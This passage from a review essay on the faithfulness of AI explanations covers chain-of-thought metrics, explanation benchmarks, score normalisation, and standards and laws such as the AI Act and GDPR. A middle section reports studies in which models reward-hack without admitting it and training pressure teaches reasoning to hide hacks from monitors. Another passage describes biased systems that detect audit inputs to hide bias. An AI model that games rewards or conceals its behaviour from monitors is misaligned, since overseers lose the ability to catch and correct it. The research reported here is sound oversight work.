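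This is a reason to prefer the parameter-based target when training a model, but not proof that it measures faithfulness. Sun and colleagues say that no gold-standard metric exists and that they tested whether metrics agree, not whether they are valid. The average gains were small, at 0.013 to 0.020 depending on the training procedure, on metrics that mostly run from −1 to 1. The parameter-based method also works poorly on mathematics and code, because making a model forget a number or a plus sign in one step may make it worse at unrelated problems.

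### A metric that ranked two models the wrong way round

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, wanted tests that need no planted hint. They proposed three requirements for faithful reasoning. A reader should be able to work out the answer from the reasoning alone. Once the reasoning is known, the question should add no information about the answer. Finally, changing the reasoning should change the answer.

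One of their metrics for the third requirement, KL-Nec, compares the model's answer probabilities with and without access to its reasoning:

KL-Nec = sum over answers a of p(a | question, reasoning) × ln [ p(a | question, reasoning) / p(a | question) ]

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives "yes" a probability of 95% after reasoning. If it would have given "yes" 50% without the reasoning, KL-Nec is 0.49. If it would have given 90%, KL-Nec is only 0.02, because the reasoning made little difference.

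To check their metrics, they took cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer and asked four language models whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. It did in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. As expected, Qwen ranked first on metrics based on gradients and on one based on how well another model could predict the answer from the reasoning. On KL-Nec it ranked second, by a statistically significant margin.

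Jia and colleagues conclude that KL-Nec is biased and shouldn't be used alone to rank models. But a model that openly writes "I will follow the professor" may not need its reasoning, since the professor's answer is already in the question. A correct measure of necessity should then give that reasoning a low score, even though it is candid. Jia and colleagues also checked the metrics against a form of hint mention judged by language models, and Young found that this kind of measure is very sensitive to the choice of judge. With only two models to rank, a useless metric would get the order right half the time, so the test is also weak support for the metrics that ranked them correctly.

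The tasks with known intermediate steps that Gur-Arieh and colleagues built would be a firmer yardstick.

### Record, justification or warning sign

Whether a trace should mention the professor depends on what the trace is for. It could be a causal record of how the model reached its answer, a justification of the answer, or a warning sign that helps people catch bad behaviour. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability, but recommends still using it for communication and monitoring. Those positions are consistent only if different uses have different standards.

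The strictest way to treat a trace as a causal record comes from Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*. They call the process faithful if the question affects the answer only through the reasoning:

p(answer | question, reasoning) = p(answer | reasoning)

The method trains a model towards this condition, then stops it from consulting the question directly while it writes the answer. One natural test is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes to match. Another is to change the question, keep the reasoning fixed, and see whether the answer stays the same.

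The loan officer's memo would satisfy even this definition. If a bank's model read that an applicant was Black, wrote an argument about her income because of it, and refused her on the basis of that argument, race would have affected the answer only through the reasoning. To catch this, an auditor would also have to change the applicant's race in the application and check whether the reasoning changed without giving race as the reason. Blocking direct access to the question also doesn't guarantee that the words of the reasoning carry all the information, because, as Wang and colleagues note, the model's internal states at each word can retain information from the question.

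If the explanation is instead read as a justification, it has to give good grounds for the answer, but it need not record every thought that led there. A judge's written opinion works the same way. Leaving out the professor is then harmless if the argument for B is sound. The right test is to check the argument. This would have worked well in Young's experiment, because the hints all favoured wrong answers and any argument for a wrong answer must contain a mistake.

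The model should also apply its stated reasons consistently. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) propose judging a model's descriptions of itself by whether they match its behaviour across many inputs. If the bank's model wrote that it refused an applicant because of a missed loan payment, a tester could remove the missed payment and ask again, or find other applicants who had missed one and see whether the model refused them too. A model could pass without having followed the steps it wrote, as long as it behaved as though it had.

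A model's reasoning is useful as a warning sign if someone who reads it catches more bad behaviour than someone who doesn't. OpenAI's post *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind the post, acknowledges that the reasoning is not the model's full computation. It can still be a useful warning sign without being a full account. In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets and the code for their metric, g-mean², in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. The metric multiplies the share of bad cases that a monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it doesn't flag. A monitor that catches 90% of bad cases and wrongly flags 20% of innocent ones scores 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72.

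Chen and colleagues found that models that exploited flaws in their scoring, a practice known as reward hacking, often did not mention it, even when nobody had trained them against a monitor. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports their conclusion that monitoring can flag bad behaviour but cannot rule it out.

Training can make a model less likely to mention reward hacking in its written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, that put pressure on the written reasoning. In a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), Google says that words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of it in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the most that a monitor relying on open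 admissions could have caught fell from 88.8% to 63.6%. In a comparable run without that pressure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

In this one small run, the words became less informative during training, so a monitorability score from before a round of training may not hold after it. That is a problem for anyone who wants to certify a model's reasoning as a reliable warning sign. The way models compute may change too. According to a press report relayed by Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique that lets it work outside the usual sequence of written steps, which could leave a monitor with less to read.

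## Why there is no accepted benchmark across models

Machine-learning researchers usually compare methods by running them on a benchmark, a fixed set of tests with fixed scoring. *ERASER* (2019) was intended as a shared benchmark for explanations, as GLUE, a popular collection of language tasks, had been for language models. Researchers have since built many more benchmarks for explanations but have not agreed on one.

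A benchmark for explanations has to hold a lot fixed. Suppose a bank wants to compare three companies' software for explaining its refusals. All three would have to explain the same scoring model's decisions about the same applicants, and in the same form, because few metrics can score both a list of reasons and a paragraph of reasoning. The bank would also have to use the same metric for all three, such as comprehensiveness, with the same settings, such as the value that replaces a removed fact. If any of these differed between the companies, a higher score might not mean a better explanation.

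### What existing benchmarks fix

*ERASER* fixed the data and the metrics but left the model open, to compare models that highlight their own reasons. It called its leaderboard a "results board" to avoid favouring any one metric. It also published the test data instead of keeping it secret, partly because it did not treat the choice of metrics as settled. It gave no faithfulness scores to two-step classifiers with a selector and a predictor, because it treated these as faithful by construction, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg later challenged.

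*OpenXAI* (2022) put datasets, explanation methods, metrics and public leaderboards into one package, and its developers promised regular updates. It covers only feature attributions, and Dembinsky and colleagues count 11 metrics in it. In *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) describe it as an attempt to fill the gap in evaluation but criticise its reliance on synthetic data.

Quantus (Hedström et al., 2023) is a toolkit for calculating metrics. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025) lists its six groups of metrics: faithfulness, robustness, localisation, complexity, randomisation and axiomatic metrics. Researchers still use and extend it. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025), for instance, contributed a new way of measuring quality. Quantus gives everyone the same code for each metric, but users still choose the model, the data, the metric and most of the settings, so two teams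 can both use it and get results that can't be compared.

Other researchers have responded to the lack of agreement by building more tools. For example, Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry (2024) noted in *BEExAI* that the field had no consensus on how to measure the quality of attributions, and offered software with their own selection of metrics.

Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 362 sources and found more than 400 metrics for evaluating explanations. They sorted these into 41 groups, of which 18 directly measure fidelity, their word for faithfulness, and three more do so in part. Few of the metrics come with a clear threshold for a good explanation. Where there is none, they suggest comparing explanations with random ones. That can show that an explanation is better than a random one, but not that it is good enough for a refusal letter.

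The field is somewhat less disordered than the number of metrics suggests, because Dembinsky and colleagues counted original proposals, not how often people use them, and eight of the 41 groups come from a single source each. But the metrics are unevenly spread across forms of explanation. The review found 25 groups that apply to feature attributions and only two that researchers had used on explanations in ordinary language. Anyone designing a benchmark for every form of explanation would have to adapt many metrics that nobody has tried outside their original setting.

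### A benchmark for circuits

Researchers who study circuits have come closer to a shared benchmark. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) chose four tasks for their benchmark, *MIB*: completing a sentence with the right name, simple arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. They chose four public language models and trained a fifth to contain a known circuit, so that they could check methods against a right answer.

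Miller and colleagues found that a circuit's score depends on which values replace the activity of the parts outside it. Mueller and colleagues therefore paired each example with a fixed altered version and took the replacement values from the model's activity on that version. They also kept some test data secret. For the name task, these data contain names and objects that do not appear in the public data, so a method can't succeed just by fitting the public examples.

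They noticed that researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some wanted to find the parts of a model that help it do a task, while others wanted every part with a strong effect, including parts that make it do worse. Mueller and colleagues gave each goal its own metric. Let f(k) be the faithfulness, by the circuit formula given earlier, of a circuit containing a fraction k of the model's connections:

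circuit performance ratio = area under f(k), as k goes from 0 to 1

circuit–model distance = area between f(k) and 1, as k goes from 0 to 1

A higher ratio is better, while the best distance is 0. A circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out parts of the model that work against the right answer. Suppose one method's circuits score 1.2 at almost every size, and another's score 0.9. The first method has the better ratio (about 1.2, compared with 0.9), but the second has the better distance from 1 (about 0.1, compared with 0.2). The first method is the better choice for learning what makes the model succeed, and the second for learning everything the model does.

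*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition in which other researchers used the benchmark. Combining several methods worked well for finding circuits, as did discarding components whose contributions were unstable. Tests on the benchmark also found that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for turning a model's internal activity into more readable features, located concepts no better than the model's individual neurons did.

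Mueller and colleagues see any benchmark as a claim about what matters in a field, and theirs covers only part of the research on faithfulness. It doesn't test attributions, rationales or chains of thought. Its largest model has 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. Not every small model can be usefully tested on every task, either. GPT-2 completes 92% of the name sentences correctly but gets no more than 10% on any other task, so there is little point in searching it for the circuits behind those other tasks.

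### Why scores do not compare across models

Even if everyone used the same data, metric and settings, the same faithfulness score could mean different things for different models. Suppose two banks both start an applicant's denial score at 0.1 and add 0.3 for a recent change of address. Bank 1, which uses the model from the earlier loan example, adds 0.6 if she has missed a card payment, a loan payment or both. Bank 2 adds 0.6 only if she has missed both. An applicant who has missed both payments and recently changed address scores 1.0 at either bank, and each of these three facts has a Shapley value of 0.3.

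Suppose both banks name the missed card payment as a reason. Without it, her score at Bank 1 would still be 1.0, because the missed loan payment is enough by itself. At Bank 2, her score would fall to 0.4. The same reason, with the same Shapley value, has a comprehensiveness of 0 at Bank 1 and 0.6 at Bank 2.

The problem remains even when each bank gives the best possible explanation, so it does not arise only because the reason is arguably worse at Bank 1, where the decision did not depend on the card payment alone. Suppose a tester asks for a ranking of the three facts, removes them in that order, and averages the three falls in the score, each measured from the original 1.0. This average is a version of the area over the perturbation curve, and higher is better.

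| | Bank 1 (either missed payment is enough) | Bank 2 (needs both) |
|---|---|---|
| Score with all three facts | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Shapley value of each fact | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Fall without the missed card payment | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average fall for the worst ranking | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Average fall for the best ranking | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The worst ranking at Bank 2 scores higher than the best one at Bank 1. A regulator who set a pass mark of 0.6 would fail every possible ranking at Bank 1 and pass every one at Bank 2.

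*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the problem with similar small models and shows that it can occur without redundancy. Two of the models add up four features, one with weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 and the other with weights of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. When all four features are present, those weights are the correct attributions. Yet the explanation scores 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, because the second relies mostly on one feature and its output falls sooner as features are removed.

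Real models differ just as much. On one dataset, Edin and colleagues found that the highest possible score averaged 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the first model but far below it for the second. Edin and colleagues also found eleven studies in leading machine-learning venues that had compared such scores across models, and warned that those studies' conclusions might be wrong.

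*ERASER* trained a separate model for each dataset and scored randomly chosen words as a baseline. It measured sufficiency, where lower is better. When the task was to judge whether one sentence followed from another, the best explanation method scored 0.389 and random words scored 0.487. On the fact-checking data, random words scored 0.122, which is better than the best method's score on the first task.

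Edin and colleagues propose rescaling each score by the best and worst that any ranking could achieve for that model and input:

normalised score = (score − worst possible score) / (best possible score − worst possible score)

Rescaling can reverse a comparison. A ranking that puts the change of address first scores 0.5 at Bank 1 and 0.7 at Bank 2. After rescaling, it scores 1 at Bank 1, because 0.5 is the highest score any ranking can get there, and 0 at Bank 2, because 0.7 is the lowest. Edin and colleagues report that rescaling can also change which of several real models appears to have the most faithful explanations.

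Finding the exact limits means trying every order of removal, and even a 12-word sentence has about 479 million. For longer texts, the method uses a search that keeps only the most promising orders, so the limits are approximate. The formula also fails when every ranking gets the same score, as would happen at a third bank that added 0.3 for each fact. Still, the formula is a clear improvement for comparing models. It measures how close a ranking comes to the best one by this metric, but not whether the metric tests the explanation's claim.

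### Whether rankings of methods carry over

A benchmark could still be useful if scores varied between models but the same explanation methods always scored highest. A bank could then choose a method that had done well on other models. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same methods do best across models, using 13 attribution methods and eight image classifiers. One classifier, ResNet-50, was a convolutional network, which builds up its analysis of an image from small neighbouring regions. The other seven were varieties of vision transformer, which divide an image into patches and use attention to combine information from them.

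The researchers used the same 1,000 photographs throughout, always explained the class the classifier had predicted, and rescaled all the heat maps in the same way. They took their metrics from Quantus and used the same settings for them throughout. They did not match the classifiers for size, so they can't fully separate the effect of a classifier's design from the effect of its size.

For each classifier, they ranked the methods by how often the most strongly highlighted pixel fell inside a box around the object. Across pairs of classifiers, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Between ResNet-50 and a transformer called EfficientViT-B2, the correlation was only 0.17. For Grad-CAM, a popular heat-map method, the top pixel fell inside the box 98% of the time on ResNet-50 and 55% on EfficientViT-B2, compared with about 60%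 for a random pixel.

Near ties may explain some of the low correlation. Eight of the 11 methods that worked on ResNet-50 hit the box at least 92% of the time, so tiny differences determined their ranking. Near ties can't explain Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT-B2, which the researchers attribute to a form of attention that lets every part of the image influence every other part.

However, hitting the box does not test faithfulness, because a faithful heat map for the classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag would miss the horse. Several other methods hit the box about 90% of the time on EfficientViT-B2, which suggests, but does not prove, that this classifier uses the object and that Grad-CAM is at fault.

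Nishankar and colleagues also measured faithfulness correlation and found no ranking of methods that could carry over between models. The averages for every method and classifier lay between −0.072 and 0.085, and the differences between methods were not statistically significant (p = 0.57). They rightly limit this conclusion to the settings they used, because they changed only 224 pixels at a time in images of about 50,000, less than half a percent, so the classifier's score may hardly have changed. A second faithfulness metric separated the methods a little better, but the result narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of metrics.

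Using the same settings for every method did not necessarily make the comparison fair, because the researchers removed all the minus signs from the heat maps before scoring them. Some methods use negative numbers for pixels that count against the predicted class, and removing the signs turns that information into an error. The study gives good reason not to choose a method for a transformer on the basis of how well it found objects on a convolutional network. It is still unknown whether faithfulness rankings carry over between the two architectures.

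### What researchers and practitioners do

Without an accepted benchmark, most researchers and practitioners choose their own ways to test explanations. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) examined 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 77% proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% formally defined what they were trying to achieve, and only 11% included a study with users.

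A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the papers and answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each. The researchers checked 25 of its answers and agreed with 88%. This adequately supports the finding that most papers propose methods, but it is weaker support for the small percentages. If the model wrongly answered "yes" for 12% of papers without a formal definition, it would report about 12% even if no paper had one. It also recorded only what the papers claimed, so the 56% includes both good and bad tests of faithfulness.

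Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Fifteen (44.1%) said that not knowing how to check the quality of an explanation had been a problem. The same number compared explanations with expert knowledge, which tests plausibility, while 12 used quantitative metrics. Eight either did not evaluate faithfulness or assumed it. Ease of use or good documentation influenced 18 people's choice of method, while rigorous research influenced only 10.

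With so few respondents, the 44.1% could easily be 30% or 60% in the wider population, even if the sample were random. The sample probably wasn't random, since the researchers acknowledge that people who find explanations useful may be more willing to answer. They suggest that practitioners ignore metrics because nobody has shown that the metrics matter for their work. That is plausible, but the reported figures would look much the same if practitioners had never learned to use the metrics.

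### Whether one leading benchmark would settle the matter

Moshkovitz and colleagues believe the field has worked in the wrong order, inventing methods before deciding what they are for. They want researchers to define their goals, make claims that an experiment could refute, and check that any automatic metric predicts success at a particular task. They would give work on new methods less priority, but not halt it.

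One objection they consider is that existing methods may be so flawed that developing a theory of them would waste effort. They reply that foundations can be goals and tests for future methods rather than theorems about today's. Another objection is that quick experiments help practitioners now, whereas foundational work may take years. They accept this but think clear principles would save more effort in the end. In their survey, 26 of the 34 respondents had found explanations at least moderately helpful, which gives the second objection some support.

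The most serious objection is that agreement may come only after researchers have methods that work. Deep learning succeeded long before anyone had a good theory of it, and explanation research might do the same. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep-learning researchers could tell they were making progress because their models' predictions became more accurate. Researchers can check an image classifier's answers against the correct labels, but they usually have no correct explanation to check an explanation method against, so a higher score may only mean that the method fits the metric better.

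That answer is strong for attributions but weaker for circuits. Researchers had studied the name-completion task for years, using "faithfulness" in different ways, before Mueller and colleagues separated the word's two meanings. The earlier confusion helped lead to clearer definitions, but someone still had to notice that researchers were pursuing two goals and write down a metric for each.

If the field adopted one benchmark, researchers could at least compare their results, and some popular methods might do badly, as sparse autoencoders did. But developers would also design methods to score well on it. Seth and Sankarapu warn that people can adjust a metric's settings to get the result they want, or optimise explanations for a metric without making them more accurate about the model. A benchmark with fixed settings would prevent the first problem. The second would remain even if the test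 data were secret, because a developer who knows the metric can optimise for it on other data. If the benchmark measured only comprehensiveness, a method designed for it would tend to score best even if users needed to know which facts were sufficient.

Separate rankings for separate claims would reduce this problem. Including models with known circuits or rules would also help, because false explanations of them are easier to catch. For tests with people, Moshkovitz and colleagues do not want a single universal benchmark, because tasks and users differ too much.

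Even a good benchmark would not show whether the bank's own letters were faithful, because it would measure how well methods did on a set of models that did not include the bank's. Dembinsky and colleagues distinguish metrics that evaluate a method in general, for example by retraining the model, from those that test the explanations of a model already in use. The bank could use a benchmark to choose its software, but it would then need to run tests of the second kind on its own model and repeat them whenever it replaced that model.

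## What standards and laws require

The bank can't wait for researchers to agree on a benchmark, because the law already requires it to explain its refusals. A law or an official standard could in principle settle the matter by specifying a metric, how to run it and a pass mark. Governments and standards bodies have written several texts about AI explanations, but most deal more with the explanation's reader than with its accuracy.

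### NIST's four principles

If anyone were going to name a metric, it might be the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement institute. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) instead proposed four principles for systems that need to be explainable:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
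- Meaningful: the intended recipients can understand the explanation.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output, or the system's process.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

NIST uses the term "explanation accuracy" for faithfulness. It made this a separate principle because a system could otherwise comply by giving clear but false explanations. Explanation accuracy differs from decision accuracy, which is whether the system's answer is right. A model can be right about an applicant but give a false explanation, or accurately explain a wrong decision.

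Phillips and colleagues reviewed many proposed tests, including infidelity, retraining without the important pixels, and randomising the model, but did not choose among them. The principle "allows for flexibility in explanation accuracy metrics" because different audiences need different amounts of detail. A neuroscience professor, for example, would describe a new finding differently to a colleague and to friends.

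This is a good reason to allow explanations of different lengths, but a weaker reason to leave the test unspecified, since even a short explanation can be false.

The NIST report also considers how good a machine's explanations have to be. Doctors and judges have to give reasons for their decisions, but Phillips and colleagues concluded from psychological research that people's explanations of their own decisions are largely unreliable. Requiring machines only to match humans, which some people think is enough, might therefore set a very low standard.

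### ISO and IEEE

In September 2025, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification that gives guidance on explaining AI systems (ISO, 2025). It requires less accuracy than NIST's principles do. It defines an explanation as a rationale or a justification, expressed in a way people can understand. A rationale identifies causes that affected the decision, while a justification is information that would be sufficient to choose the decision, "without assumption on the set of causes" that actually affected it.

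The program described earlier reads an applicant's card record first and, if it finds a missed payment, never looks at her loan record. Suppose she has missed payments on both, and the bank's letter cites only the loan. The missed loan payment would have raised her score just as much, so the letter seems to qualify as a justification, and therefore as an explanation. But because the program never considered the loan, the letter would fail NIST's test of explanation accuracy, and it might well break the US rule that lenders must give the reasons they actually used.

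ISO also allows explanations for end users to "optimize for comprehension (and control) over faithfulness to the inner-workings". In context, this is fairly innocent, because several factors may have influenced a decision and an applicant has more use for the ones she can change. Choosing which true factors to mention doesn't make an explanation false, but the wording also permits explanations that misrepresent the factors.

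The specification does define "behavioural accuracy", which is how closely the decisions an explanation leads someone to expect match the system's actual decisions. If an explanation implies that the bank refuses everyone who has missed a payment, its behavioural accuracy depends on how often the bank refuses such people. NIST's report warns that this is not enough, because an explanation can reproduce a model's predictions and still mislead people. For example, a rule based on income might match most of the decisions of a model that used race.

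The specification also covers the evaluation of explanations, but its introduction describes it as a "non-exhaustive taxonomy and list of approaches" that organisations can use. The drafters were aware that explanations can mislead. ISO's March 2025 draft had an annex on concerns and limitations, with headings for over-interpretation and excessive persuasion.

The IEEE, a professional association of engineers that also writes technical standards, has finished one document on explainable AI and is working on another. It approved the finished one, number 2894, in February 2024 (IEEE, 2024). This document is a guide, which in the IEEE's system means that it suggests approaches but does not impose requirements. In its summary, the IEEE promises "measurable solutions to evaluate AI systems in terms of explainability", but the properties it gives as examples (availability, resiliency, accuracy,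 safety, security and privacy) all describe the AI system and not its explanations.

The unfinished document, P2976, is more ambitious. According to IEEE's *Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), it will set out mandatory and optional requirements for a system "to be recognized as explainable" and distinguish partially from fully explainable systems. It could therefore contain some threshold, but drafters could base it on the type of model, counting a short table of points as fully explainable and a neural network as partially explainable, without measuring any explanation.

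The work is running late. The original authorisation, IEEE's *Standard for XAI* (2021), gave January 2024 as the expected date for a draft's first ballot. In October 2025 a committee recommended extending the project to the end of 2027, according to IEEE's *New Standards Committee (NesCom) Recommendations* (2025). IEEE approved the revised project that November and still listed it as a project in June 2026.

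### The AI Act

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Two of its articles deal with explanation, and both apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including those used for credit scoring. Article 13 requires a provider (the company that develops a system) to make the system transparent enough for deployers (the organisations that use it) to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Under Article 86, someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on the system's output can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

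Neither article names a metric or a threshold for explanations. Article 13 requires providers to state how accurate their systems' outputs are and which metrics they used, but for explanations it requires them only to describe, where applicable, what the system can do to help explain its output. The Act doesn't specify how to detect a false explanation, though such an explanation would hardly be "meaningful". *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) cites an analysis that found the Act's rules so abstract that it is hard to derive specific metrics from them.

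The main duties do not apply yet, because the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them in July 2026. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses of AI listed in the Act's Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. Credit assessment falls under the earlier date, according to the National Law Review. The postponement covers Article 13. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act, but it depends on the postponed rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so it probably has little effect before those dates.

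According to the regulation's preamble, compliance was more burdensome than expected because harmonised standards were late. European standards bodies write these standards at the European Commission's request, and a provider who follows one is legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. A harmonised standard could therefore give Europe a common test of faithfulness without any change to the Act.

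When the Act was still a proposal, *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021) set out minimum requirements for a metric for this purpose. The metric should help people assess risks to their rights, suit every kind of AI system the Act regulates, take account of the explanation's goal, and be intelligible and accessible. Faithfulness is not among these requirements. The requirement to suit every kind of system would also be hard to meet, since even the two simple bank models compared earlier could not sensibly share a pass mark.

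### The Dun & Bradstreet case

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives Europeans a right to some explanation of certain automated decisions about them. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase the EU's Court of Justice interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the judgment, because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked about the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and gave her a score that suggested her credit was very good. The score conflicted with the refusal, so anyone could see without a metric that something was wrong. But if Dun & Bradstreet had sent her a suitably low score and lied only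 about the weights, she would have had no way to tell.

The Court held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. For a profile like CK's, the Court suggested it could be sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is the closest any of these texts comes to a specification. Anyone with access to the model could check such an explanation by changing the data and seeing whether the result changes as described. But the Court offered this as one acceptable approach and did not say which changes to test.

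The Austrian court had also appointed an expert, who proposed a way of checking. Dun & Bradstreet would have to disclose the data it used about CK, the formula, the value it assigned her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. CK could then recalculate her own score. The company would also have to list scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether it really used that rule.

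An explanation that CK can easily read doesn't give her the information she would need to check it, which is hard to read. That information may also include other people's data and, as Dun & Bradstreet claimed, trade secrets. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) reports that a company must disclose a claimed trade secret to a court or supervisory authority for assessment. This lets an independent body see how the system works, but only to decide how much the person may see, and the Court did not prescribe a test of accuracy.

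### Who chooses the test

These texts differ in force and in what they ask for, but most of them leave the choice of test to the organisation that has to provide the explanation:

| Text | Force | What it asks of an explanation | Who chooses the test of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Four Principles*, by Phillips and colleagues | Proposal | Understandable, and correct about the system | Whoever applies the principles |
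| TS 6254, from ISO | Guidance | Suited to the stakeholder's objectives | Whoever applies the guidance |
| 2894, from IEEE | Guidance | Understandable to people | Whoever applies the guidance |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Law, postponed | Lets deployers interpret the output | The provider |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Law, probably little effect yet | Clear and meaningful | The deployer |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Law | Intelligible, and about the procedure actually applied | The company, unless an authority or court intervenes |

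Under the AI Act, the provider of a credit-scoring system will even assess its own compliance, though public authorities can investigate later.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that post-hoc explanations cannot provide the transparency the law intends when the parties have opposed interests. For example, a bank that refuses an applicant wants its decision to stand, while she may want to overturn it. A complex model's decision has many possible explanations, depending on the method and its settings, and nobody can show that one of them is uniquely correct, so the bank can pick the one that suits it. Bordt and colleagues conclude that other mechanisms would often serve the law's aims better.

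The earlier loan example shows how easy this would be. Suppose the bank does not want to disclose that it penalises people for moving house. If its letters give one reason, it can choose the reason by sufficiency, which ranks a missed payment above the change of address. If its letters give two, it can switch to comprehensiveness, which ranks the two missed payments highest. Either way, the letter is true but omits the change of address, and the bank can cite a well-known metric. This wouldn't work for an applicant who had moved house but never missed a payment, because only the move would have raised her score and both metrics would identify it.

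A dishonest company could make an unfair system look fair. Phillips and colleagues describe research in which a biased system detected the slightly altered inputs that explanation tools use and behaved differently on them, which hid its bias. A company could also explain an unfair model with simpler models that approximate it but look much fairer, a practice called "fairwashing".

A single metric written into law would suit few purposes. If the law required comprehensiveness and the bank's letters gave one reason, the applicant in the loan example would learn nothing about her missed payments. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) also rejects a single metric and proposes something like a nutrition label, which would state an explanation's purpose and score it for accuracy, elaborateness, faithfulness and interpretability. The label would be more informative, but its faithfulness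 score would still need an agreed test, just as food labels depend on laboratories having agreed ways to measure sugar.

The available metrics may also not be good enough to write into law. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) tested existing metrics in two experiments on explanations whose fidelity was known, and every metric scored them far below their true fidelity. The paper attributes this to the metrics' sensitivity to unfamiliar inputs, and describes them as especially unsuitable for problems with few possible answers. Deciding whether to approve a loan is one such problem, since it has only two possible answers.

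Companies would also try to game a fixed metric. If they knew how the regulator altered its test inputs, they could more easily build a system that recognised those inputs. Letting companies choose the metric does not solve this problem, because they would have less need to cheat if they could pick one that favoured their system. The objection that one metric suits few purposes is much weaker against a rule for a single purpose, such as refusing credit.

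### Why decision accuracy was easier to measure

NIST's report contrasts explanation accuracy with decision accuracy, which researchers already have standard ways to measure. If a bank's model predicts that 1,000 borrowers will repay their loans and 930 do, then 93% of those predictions were correct, and every auditor with the same records will get the same figure.

Each measure of decision accuracy has a fixed definition, and the bank can record whether a borrower repaid without knowing how the model works. Auditors may still prefer different measures, depending on which kind of mistake they care about more, and the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

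Faithfulness has no such record, because the bank's files show who repaid but not which explanation of each decision was correct. A prediction that someone will repay is also either right or wrong, while a list of reasons may be too vague to be either. An auditor can calculate decision accuracy from real cases without choosing how to alter them. An accuracy of 93% also means the same thing for two models tested on the same borrowers, but a comprehensiveness score does not.

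## Assessing performance and explainability together

The bank's choice of model affects both the accuracy of its decisions and the quality of its letters. If it replaced its neural network, whose explanations may be hard to verify, with a short table of points, anyone could check its reasons, but it might lend to more people who default. Comparing models only on accuracy would ignore the letters, and comparing them only on faithfulness would favour a points table even if it predicted badly. Researchers have therefore proposed several ways of judging performance and explainability together.

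### Whether accuracy costs interpretability

Many people assume that a model has to become less readable to become more accurate. A model that can represent more complicated patterns should predict better but will be harder to follow.

The bank's model from the earlier loan example shows how this could happen. In that model, a second missed payment adds nothing to the first. Suppose each of the model's three facts is on record for half of all applicants, and the facts are unrelated. The best-fitting table that gives each fact its own points starts at 0.25 and adds 0.3 for each fact, and it gets every applicant's score wrong by 0.15.

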